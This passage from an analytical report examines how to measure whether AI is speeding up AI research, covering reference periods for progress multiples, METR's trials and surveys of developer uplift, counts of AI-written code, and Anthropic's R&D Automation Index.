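A fixed reference period keeps the standard constant. Suppose progress runs at one unit a year through 2025 and at two units a year from 2026. The multiple measured against a period ending in 2025 is 2x every year from 2026. The multiple measured against a rolling average of the previous two years is 2x in 2026, 1.33x in 2027 and 1x in 2028, even though progress has not slowed. A rolling period can also miss gradual acceleration altogether. If the pace rises by a quarter every year, the rolling multiple stays at 1.39x, while the pace itself more than doubles within four years.

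Fixed reference periods become outdated, however. Benchmarks that could distinguish between 2018 models are useless for comparing today's, and the multiple permanently includes every improvement since then that AI did not contribute to. OpenAI's reference year, 2024, has a different problem. It contains the break that Epoch found, so an assessor could defend using either a slow or a fast stretch of that year.

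Anthropic now uses a rate in between, the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This reference pace can rise when people find better methods, as they did with reasoning models, but it should stop rising once AI is doing much of the work. This is a better approach than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. But somebody has to decide when AI's help became significant, and the policy contains no test for that. If the chosen date is too late, the reference pace will already include AI's help and the multiple will be too low. Three generations also take less time as models arrive faster, so a short period of lucky progress could set the reference pace.

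METR's assessment of Anthropic put the company's recent pace at 1.9x its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That period starts at about the time of the break in Epoch's index, so METR was using the faster of the two historical rates. If Anthropic's index sped up in 2024 by the same proportion as Epoch's, the multiple against the earlier pace would be about 3.6x. On the other hand, Infobae reports that METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

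### Whose progress, and which models

Anthropic's 2024 threshold was based on progress in the world's most capable model, while METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's own models. The two can give different results because a company that starts behind can catch up quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already found. Its rate of progress will then be a high multiple of its past rate, even if the world's best models are improving no faster than before.

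Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate dropped from 1.9x to 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. In the first case, 1.9x is too high. Across all the alternative analysis choices METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

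For a duty on internal use, the company's own pace seems the better main measure, since its staff and security have to keep up with the models it has. The pace of the world frontier is a useful check. If the company's multiple is high and the world's is not, the assessor should look for signs that the company is catching up before attributing its speedup to AI.

The data should include unreleased models for the same reason, but in both periods. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022 as well as the three from 2026. An assessor who adds unreleased models only to the recent period is comparing all of the company's recent models with only the released ones from the earlier period.

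Dating models inconsistently can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose the scores of a developer's models rise by 15 points a year, and each model is released four months after its training ends. An assessor dates the older models by their release but the newest, which is unreleased, by the end of its training. A model released in October 2025 finished training in June 2025. If the newest finished training in October 2026, it came 16 months later and scores 20 points more. The assessor's chart shows them only 12 months apart, so progress appears to have sped up by a third, from 15 to 20 points a year.

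The reference rate and the current rate also have to come from the same index. Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes can show different trends over the same months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation for this, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while advanced mathematics accounts for more of the change in Epoch's. Dividing Anthropic's current 28.8 points a year by Epoch's 15 would mix two scales.

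### What forecasters made of a threefold year

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on how likely such an acceleration is. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting events in general. METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That threshold is an acceleration multiple of 3x, sustained for two years.

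At Anthropic's rough average of 35-fold a year, six years of growth comes to about 1.8 billion-fold. The last two-year period that could qualify begins in January 2027.

METR defined the growth in effective compute between two models as the extra computation developers would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available when they built the earlier one, with about three months to adapt to the larger scale. Applying this definition requires deciding when two very different models perform equally well. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses much of what reasoning models gained after pretraining. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other investigations. No such panel exists, so the definition works for a forecast but would be hard to use as a legal trigger.

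The experts gave the threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. When METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. They thought the component most likely to accelerate was improvements after pretraining, for which Anthropic had only an informal estimate.

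With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, these probabilities are weak evidence about the future. The survey is more useful for showing how easily forecasters can end up with different reference periods in mind. METR worked with experts on the wording and still saw signs in the written answers that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The survey's introduction describes 3x as fitting the three years of progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into every year. Those three years run from 2022 to 2025 and include more than a year of the faster trend that Epoch found, whereas the formal question uses 2018 to 2024. A forecaster who relied on the introduction may have had a different speed in mind from one who relied on the question.

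### A checklist for a usable reference rate

Before anyone measures the current pace, the developer or regulator should publish:

- The unit, and the trigger as a number in that unit. "30 index points in 12 months" leaves less room for argument than "double".
- The start and end dates, with a reason for each that does not depend on the multiple it produces.
- A rule for one-off jumps that applies equally to the reference period and the current one.
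- Whether the period can move, who may move it, and how they will decide when AI's help became significant.
- Whose models count. If the assessor calculates multiples for both the company and the world frontier, the rule should specify which one triggers the duty.
- Whether a model's date is the end of its training or its release, and a list of the unreleased models in each period.
- The source of every component of the rate, with a range for any that rests on an informal estimate and the threshold recalculated at both ends of that range.
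- The multiple against at least one other plausible period. If a different period would reverse the decision, the assessor should have to explain the choice in public.

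## Measuring staff speed-up with controlled experiments

A reference rate measures how fast a company used to progress, but not how much AI now helps its staff. The most direct way to find that out is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns work to be done with or without an AI tool. Random assignment should make the two sets of work alike in other respects, so a large enough difference in speed probably comes from the tool. OpenAI's High level concerns staff output, so a trial like this could test it fairly directly. A trial is only a first step in testing a threshold on the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's.

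METR has run two controlled trials on programmers. The first gave a clear and surprising result, and the second ran into problems that a company would also face if it tested its own researchers.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

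Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes, and split any job longer than two hours into smaller ones if possible. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned each job, with equal odds, to be done with AI allowed or with generative AI banned. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Programmers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

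METR defined the tasks before randomly deciding whether programmers could use AI on them, which kept AI from changing what it measured. The programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a trial that counted lines would have made AI look very successful.

The jobs took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. The programmers finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On raw averages, the AI jobs took 34% longer, but the forecasts showed that chance had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

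The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists' forecasts were further off, though METR offered to pay them for accuracy: 34 economists predicted a 39% cut on average, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. A 20% cut in time is an uplift of 1.25, while the measured uplift was 0.84, so the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%.

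The participants' time forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. An assessor therefore can't assume that people who can estimate how long their work will take can also accurately report their own uplift.

METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it when it didn't help. They already knew the code very well, while AI performed poorly on such large codebases and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. AI was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when using AI, and more of it writing prompts, checking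 the output and waiting. METR checked 54 recordings for forbidden use of AI and found only three cases.

Some of this probably carries over to an AI company, which also has expert staff and a large private codebase. But AI researchers write a lot of short, new code for single experiments, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a big speed-up on small new projects. They also expected better models to change the result. The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools, so no company should use it to estimate its uplift in late 2026.

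### The follow-up METR stopped trusting

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and data on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't show that AI saved time.

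METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than it measured. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it were more likely to refuse to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had left out some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI.

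A hypothetical programmer has eight jobs that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten would take her 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, an uplift of 2. She submits only the first eight to the trial because she doesn't want to spend 20 hours on work that AI could do in two. The trial therefore compares 40 hours with 36 and measures an uplift of 1.11.

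On the other hand, the full 2x could be too high. If she would never have done the two long jobs by hand, AI has given her two extra results rather than saved her 36 hours, and those results may be worth less than the time they would have taken by hand. Participants told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit AI's strengths.

Some programmers were less likely to finish a job once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Others ran an AI agent on one job while they worked on something else, and couldn't say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

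### Trials closer to AI research

Most other trials cover ordinary programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised, with designs that varied widely. One of the largest trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the trial found an average gain of 26%, but little or no gain for senior developers who knew their code. The finding for senior developers fits METR's 2025 result, though the large trial used older models and an output measure that AI can raise without producing more useful work.

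Controlled evidence on research itself is scarce. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research work to AI agents, cites trials on programming and customer service for a sense of scale, but notes that neither measured research. The closest trial is in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one published result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five by hand, with web search allowed but no AI, and five with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model working as a coding agent.

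Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because a three-hour limit cut off five of the 25 manual sessions and none of the agent sessions. The agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without help beyond the initial setup, so people may have spent far less than half as much of their own time when using it, but the trial measured the length of the sessions rather than the human work in them.

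This is still weak evidence about speed-up among a company's researchers. The five participants also helped write the paper, and they knew when they were using the agent. Nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct. The researchers picked papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes, which excludes most of the waiting that slows down work on large models. Reproducing a result is also a more clearly defined task than finding a new one. Even so, the difference from 2025 is striking, and larger than most of the gains in the older programming trials.

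### What the comparison should be

A company that copies METR's design will probably have the same problems as METR, and more of them, since its staff rely on AI more than most programmers do. The simplest change is to compare the newest model with the previous one, so that nobody has to work without AI. Staff would then have less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold the tasks where AI helps them most. The company would also learn how much the new model adds, which it needs to know before giving everyone access.

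The disadvantage is that the trial no longer measures total uplift. A company could estimate the total by multiplying the results of successive trials, so that a 1.5x gain from one model and a 1.3x gain from the next make 1.95x. But the errors compound. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval around 1.95x runs from about 1.5x to 2.6x. This method also assumes that people do the same mix of work throughout, which they don't.

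To keep the chain of comparisons tied to a no-AI baseline, the company could occasionally run a short trial that compares work with and without AI, using set tasks and generous pay. METR is considering both shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks. The baseline will shift over time, though, because people who haven't written code by hand for a year are likely to be slower at it than they were in 2024, which would exaggerate the uplift.

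A company has an advantage over METR because it already keeps lists of its teams' planned work. An assessor can draw tasks at random from these lists instead of asking people to volunteer them. If a task is too urgent to include, the researcher should have to exclude it before the draw, and the assessor should publish the number of excluded tasks and how long they were likely to take.

### Tasks, people or teams

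Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI is the most efficient design, because the same researcher works under both conditions and differences in skill between people largely cancel out. It fails when people work on several tasks at once, and it misses any benefit from reorganising a whole job around AI.

Assigning whole people solves both problems but requires a much larger trial. METR notes that it would also make refusals worse, since people in the group without AI would have to give it up for everything. This matters less within a company that compares two models, but contamination may matter more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other may share information, and that people in the control group can use AI outside the test. A researcher without the new model can ask a colleague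 who has it to run something on it.

Assigning whole teams keeps most of that sharing inside one group, but a company has few teams. Staggering access is a practical way to assign them. A company with 12 research teams could randomly pick four to get the new model immediately, four to get it two weeks later and four to get it two weeks after that. In each of the first four weeks, the assessor compares teams that have the model with teams still waiting for it. Anything that affects the whole company that week, such as a broken computing cluster, affects both groups. The order has to be random because managers would otherwise probably give the model first to the teams most eager to use it.

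Everyone gets the model within a month, so staff have little reason to object. The trial does slow the company down, since two thirds of the teams start late. The window is also short, because a company that trains models as quickly as Anthropic did in 2026 may have its next model ready before a trial of the last one ends. Four weeks is enough to time engineering tasks, but most research projects won't have finished.

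### Hours, days and finished work

A trial can measure how long a task takes from start to finish, how many hours of staff time it takes, or what people produce. With AI agents, these measures can differ widely. Suppose a researcher could write some analysis code in four hours without AI. Instead she spends 20 minutes describing it to an agent, which works for three hours, and then 40 minutes checking the result. The task still takes four hours from start to finish, so the uplift in calendar time is 1. She spent one hour on it, so the uplift in staff time is 4.

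Staff time is the better measure of how much more a company's researchers can get done. Calendar time matters more for a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last, because freeing up a researcher's hours doesn't make the next experiment start sooner. An assessor should record both, and take the start and end times of each task from computer logs where possible.

During the three hours the agent works, she may start two more agents on other tasks, which leaves no sensible way to divide her time among the three. One solution is to measure how much work she completes each week instead of timing single tasks. Before the trial, a colleague estimates how long each task on her list would take without AI. The assessor then randomly assigns whole weeks to the old model or the new one, and adds up the estimated hours of the tasks she completes each week. If she completes 60 hours' worth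 in a typical week with the old model and 90 with the new one, the new model's uplift over the old is 1.5. METR's programmers could forecast task length fairly well, so such estimates can serve as weights. Agents she starts on a Friday with one model will still be running on Monday, so the assessor should ignore the first day or so of each week.

Counting finished work requires a definition of "finished" that staff can't loosen. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used only five. An assessor who chooses among them after seeing the data can get almost any answer, so the assessor must fix the main measure in advance.

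Quality reviewers should also not know which tool each researcher used. Researchers can usually tell which tool they have, but the assessor can remove their names and the AI's signatures from the code before an expert grades it. The expert checks that the code works and that the experiment tests what it is supposed to test. Time anyone spends on repairs in the following weeks should count towards the original task. Otherwise a model that produces quick but faulty work will look successful during the trial.

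Abandoned tasks have to stay in the analysis, in the group they were randomly assigned to. If researchers give up on the hardest tasks when they have only the old model, dropping those tasks makes work with the old model look faster than it was. This error and the three-hour cap both make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

### How many tasks are enough

Task times vary widely, and a few very long tasks can dominate an average. Assessors therefore usually compare the logarithms of the times, which also turns a ratio into a difference. With natural logarithms, a 2x speed-up is a difference of 0.69 and a 1.2x speed-up is a difference of 0.18.

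A trial needs about 33 tasks in each arm to detect a 2x speed-up, and about 470 to detect a 1.2x speed-up. These figures assume that the standard deviation of task times is one natural log unit, so a task one standard deviation longer than the typical one takes about 2.7 times as long. They also assume that the assessor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect and wants an 80% chance of detecting the speed-up. The number of tasks per arm is about 15.7 divided by the square of the natural log of the speed-up, where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% and 80% chances.

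| True uplift | Tasks per arm | Tasks per arm, using forecasts | People per arm, ten tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,730 | 1,110 | 480 |
| 1.2x | 470 | 300 | 130 |
| 1.5x | 96 | 61 | 27 |
| 2x | 33 | 21 | 10 |

Forecasts help because they explain some of the variation in task times in advance. If they correlate with actual times at 0.6 on the log scale, they remove 36% of the variance, so the assessor needs 36% fewer tasks. The last column covers trials that use no forecasts and assign each person, rather than each task, to one condition. It assumes that a fifth of the variance comes from differences between people, so ten tasks from one person provide less information than ten tasks from ten people. These trials need 2.8 times as many tasks as trials that assign tasks individually without forecasts. Detecting a 1.2x effect takes about 260 people in total, more than many companies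 could spare.

METR's 2025 trial was more precise than the table suggests. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other, and a standard deviation of one log unit, its confidence interval would have run from about 7% less time to 53% more. The actual interval was 2% to 39% more time, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 log units after METR adjusted for forecasts of how long each task would take.

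These sample sizes are for detecting any speed-up at all, but most thresholds require showing that the speed-up exceeds a particular size. Suppose a framework required a company to act if staff uplift exceeded 2x, and the true uplift was 2.4x. To show that uplift was over the threshold, the assessor would have to distinguish 2.4x from 2x, a ratio of 1.2, which again takes about 470 tasks per arm. A trial with 33 tasks per arm would easily show that AI helps, but an estimate of 2x would come with an interval from about 1.2x to 3.2x.

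This precision matters because a threshold is a go/no-go decision, and an assessor who relies on a small descriptive study will have no good answer when the company disputes the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should instead describe how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them, but only on the grounds that regulators don't yet use the results for go/no-go decisions. Description is still useful for finding out why a tool helps, as METR's screen recordings were. STREAM's advice to state what an experiment has the statistical power to show, and what it doesn't, suits both kinds of study.

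### A faster researcher in the same company

Even a large, well-run trial misses some research work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Few of their decisions about what to try appear on a task list, and the wait for results can outlast the trial. Trials also leave out the work of agents that run without any human direction, because there is no researcher to assign to either group.

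Trials can also overstate the speed-up when both groups share the same computers, because one group's experiments can displace the other's. Suppose two teams each run 50 experiments a week on a shared cluster that is always full. One team gets the new model, writes experiments three times as fast and fills the queue, so it now runs 75 a week and the other team runs 25. The measured uplift is threefold, but the company still runs 100 experiments a week. The assessor can prevent this by giving each team a fixed share of the chips. The team with the new model would then run no more experiments than before, though it might choose better ones or spend less time on each.

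A trial can measure staff speed-up accurately and still be a poor guide to how much the company's AI progress has sped up. In METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, while benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little effort. A good trial would replace those estimates with a measurement, but even if it confirmed the 12x figure, the benchmark figure would still be 1.9x.

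## Reading surveys, code counts and usage records

A controlled trial takes months, so most claims that AI has sped up a company's research rest on evidence that is quicker to gather, such as staff surveys, counts of merged code and AI usage records. These measures usually show much larger effects than the pace of progress does. Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024, and in its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Yet in August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

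All three figures could be right, because code, personal output and research progress are different things. Before a company uses an easily collected measure as evidence on a threshold, it needs to know which of these the measure tracks and whether it tends to be too high or too low.

### What staff think AI is worth

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and it published the results in May. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked about speed, meaning how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, and separately about the value of the work. The median answer was 3x on speed and between 1.4x and 2x on three questions about value.

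METR illustrates the difference between speed-up and added value with an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose she spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website, which would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't help with her other 36 hours of work. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so her speed-up is 3.9x. But she would never have built the website without AI. If it is worth as much to her as eight hours of her usual work, AI has raised the value of her week by only a tenth.

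Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking its staff about projects they would have worked on without AI. METR guesses that respondents instead think about their current work, which includes many tasks worth doing only because AI makes them easier.

Value is closer to what a threshold on research progress should measure, but people find it hard to estimate. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the month's value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should have been inverses, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half as much value in one, but they didn't match.

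In its survey, METR used the same wording for three dates and got median estimates of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and a median forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what the programmers in METR's first trial expected from AI at about that time, but AI slowed them down. The survey covered a much wider group, so the trial result doesn't prove the survey's 2025 estimate wrong, but it is a reason not to treat 2x as a measurement.

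METR had other reasons for doubt. Its own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It found one person who did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample was also not random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI.

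A company can still learn from the trend. If staff overstate their uplift by half every time, the error cancels when the company compares one survey with the next, and a rise from 1.3x to 2x is still a 54% increase. This works only if the same people answer the same question and their optimism stays constant, so METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants. It also advises AI companies to ask about value and to survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people using the tools. A stricter check would be to ask staff how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them.

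Some errors lead surveys to understate AI's effect. Chan and colleagues note that when AI takes over a task completely, people may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. Staff can also get used to a tool and stop noticing how much it helps. Overall, though, METR finds that surveys have tended to show bigger gains than field experiments.

### How much code, and whose

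Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

A share like this is a poor measure of how much work people still do. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to be typing 60% more code by hand. Anthropic explains that the remaining code includes automatically generated files, and that its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

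The share also doesn't measure the total amount of code. Two companies where AI writes 80% of the code would report the same share even if one produced eight times as much code as the other. Because the share can't exceed 100%, it changes slowly when AI's output may be growing fastest. When it rises from 80% to 90%, AI goes from writing four lines for each line it didn't write to writing nine.

Outsiders can count only the AI use that leaves traces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found traces in 17% of proposed changes by the end of the period it covered. That is a lower bound on AI use, and public code may differ a lot from companies' private code.

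Anthropic gives the baseline for its 8x volume figure as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make 8x a stronger claim. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would not have devoted that time to the work, so the fixes did not save four years of engineering.

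Anthropic also uses logs of coding sessions to track how well Claude does its work. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. The rate can therefore rise because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because busy engineers stop correcting them, and it can fall when engineers give Claude harder work.

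The company's choice of sessions matters just as much. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed this, but a company that reported only the first number would make its model look like a better researcher than its staff.

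### When activity outruns results

The best evidence on what happens after code volume jumps comes from an ordinary software company, studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's technology chief announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that an engineer submits for others to check. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

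The company hit its target, with active developers going from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Anything that affected everyone at once, such as pressure from management, should cancel out. Their main estimate was that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, increased output 1.46x.

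Other reasonable methods gave different estimates from the same records. Two that compared AI users only with people who hadn't started yet estimated average gains since adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more. They also warn that developers chose when to adopt AI, so none of the estimates is as reliable as one from a randomised trial. An AI company has the same kind of records and could run the same analysis cheaply, but it should publish the whole range of results.

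Most of the burden fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code achieved.

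Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in its own human code review. AI reviewers may not remove it, since developers who used them found it no easier to keep up, according to a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

The same paper cites a study which found that AI redistributed developers' effort without making them more productive, because the extra reviewing offset the extra code. Even when output does rise, a count of merged code doesn't show whether an AI company has found methods that make its next model better.

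AI companies may gain more from AI tools than the firm He and colleagues studied, because they have a lot of new code. The firm's developers gained about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, and the second figure was not statistically significant. But the firm put no limits on spending for AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

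### Counting the work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code.

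The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that AI "collaborates" at AL3, where it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task under supervision after a person gives it a high-level request. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

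The index doesn't measure speed, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the figures as the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the building of future models. Suppose a company's staff finish 100 research tasks a month, and AI leads none of them. Six months later they still finish those 100 tasks, and AI leads 35 new ones that nobody had time for before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but if the new tasks are minor, research has barely sped up. If AI had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, the index would also be 26%, but staff would have gained a lot of free time.

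The jump from 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between levels falls. At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 in August. If much of that work was just below AL4, a small improvement in Claude or a slightly looser reading of "most of a task" could move a large share of it to AL4 in a few months. The average level across all work would change more gradually, and outsiders could calculate it if Anthropic published the full split between levels.

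Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Work that people discuss in writing is easier to rate than work they do alone or that agents do unprompted, and a model may rate other models too generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. An assessor could address much of this by having people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings. The same model should rate both the February and August records, so that a change of rater isn't mistaken for a change in the work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators embedded in the company verify metrics like this one.

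### What a company could report now

Chan and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They recommend using several at once because each has different weaknesses. Companies already publish results for two of them, tests of how well models do research tasks and tests for misaligned behaviour. A third, a staff survey, is easy to run. Four more could come mostly from information companies already hold: the number of researchers on each team, how the company divides its compute, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

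The spending share, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, should rise as a company replaces human work with machines. It can also change for other reasons. A company that spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89% even if its researchers work as before. If it then has to double salaries to compete with rivals, the share drops back to 80%. A more useful version would compare payroll with only the compute that runs AI for the company's own staff. Over nine months, spending on one coding tool at the company He and colleagues studied grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month. A rise of that size would be too small to notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions on training runs.

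Splitting compute by use helps separate these cases, but the split has to cover a long enough period. Anthropic published a split for a single week in July 2026, when about 6% of its research compute went to safety work. If a large training run doubled total research compute the following week, the same amount of safety work would account for about 3%.

An assessor needs researcher headcount to rule out hiring as the cause of faster progress, though headcount doesn't measure acceleration either. It is also a weak signal of automation. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, so a company might keep hiring while AI does a growing share of the work.

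Permission lists may be the most useful of the four for regulating internal use. When a list changes from "agents may propose training runs" to "agents may start training runs", the change provides a date and a specific event to inspect. Permission lists record what AI is allowed to do, which may be more than it does.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how researchers spend their time, using software that sorts on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments and checking AI's work. The software would take some months to build, raise privacy concerns and miss thinking that happens away from the screen. Tracking is still worth the trouble, because an assessor can't work out how much research speeds up when coding gets faster without knowing how much of the week researchers spend coding. A company that doesn't want to monitor screens could start by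 asking a random sample of staff to keep a diary for one week each quarter.

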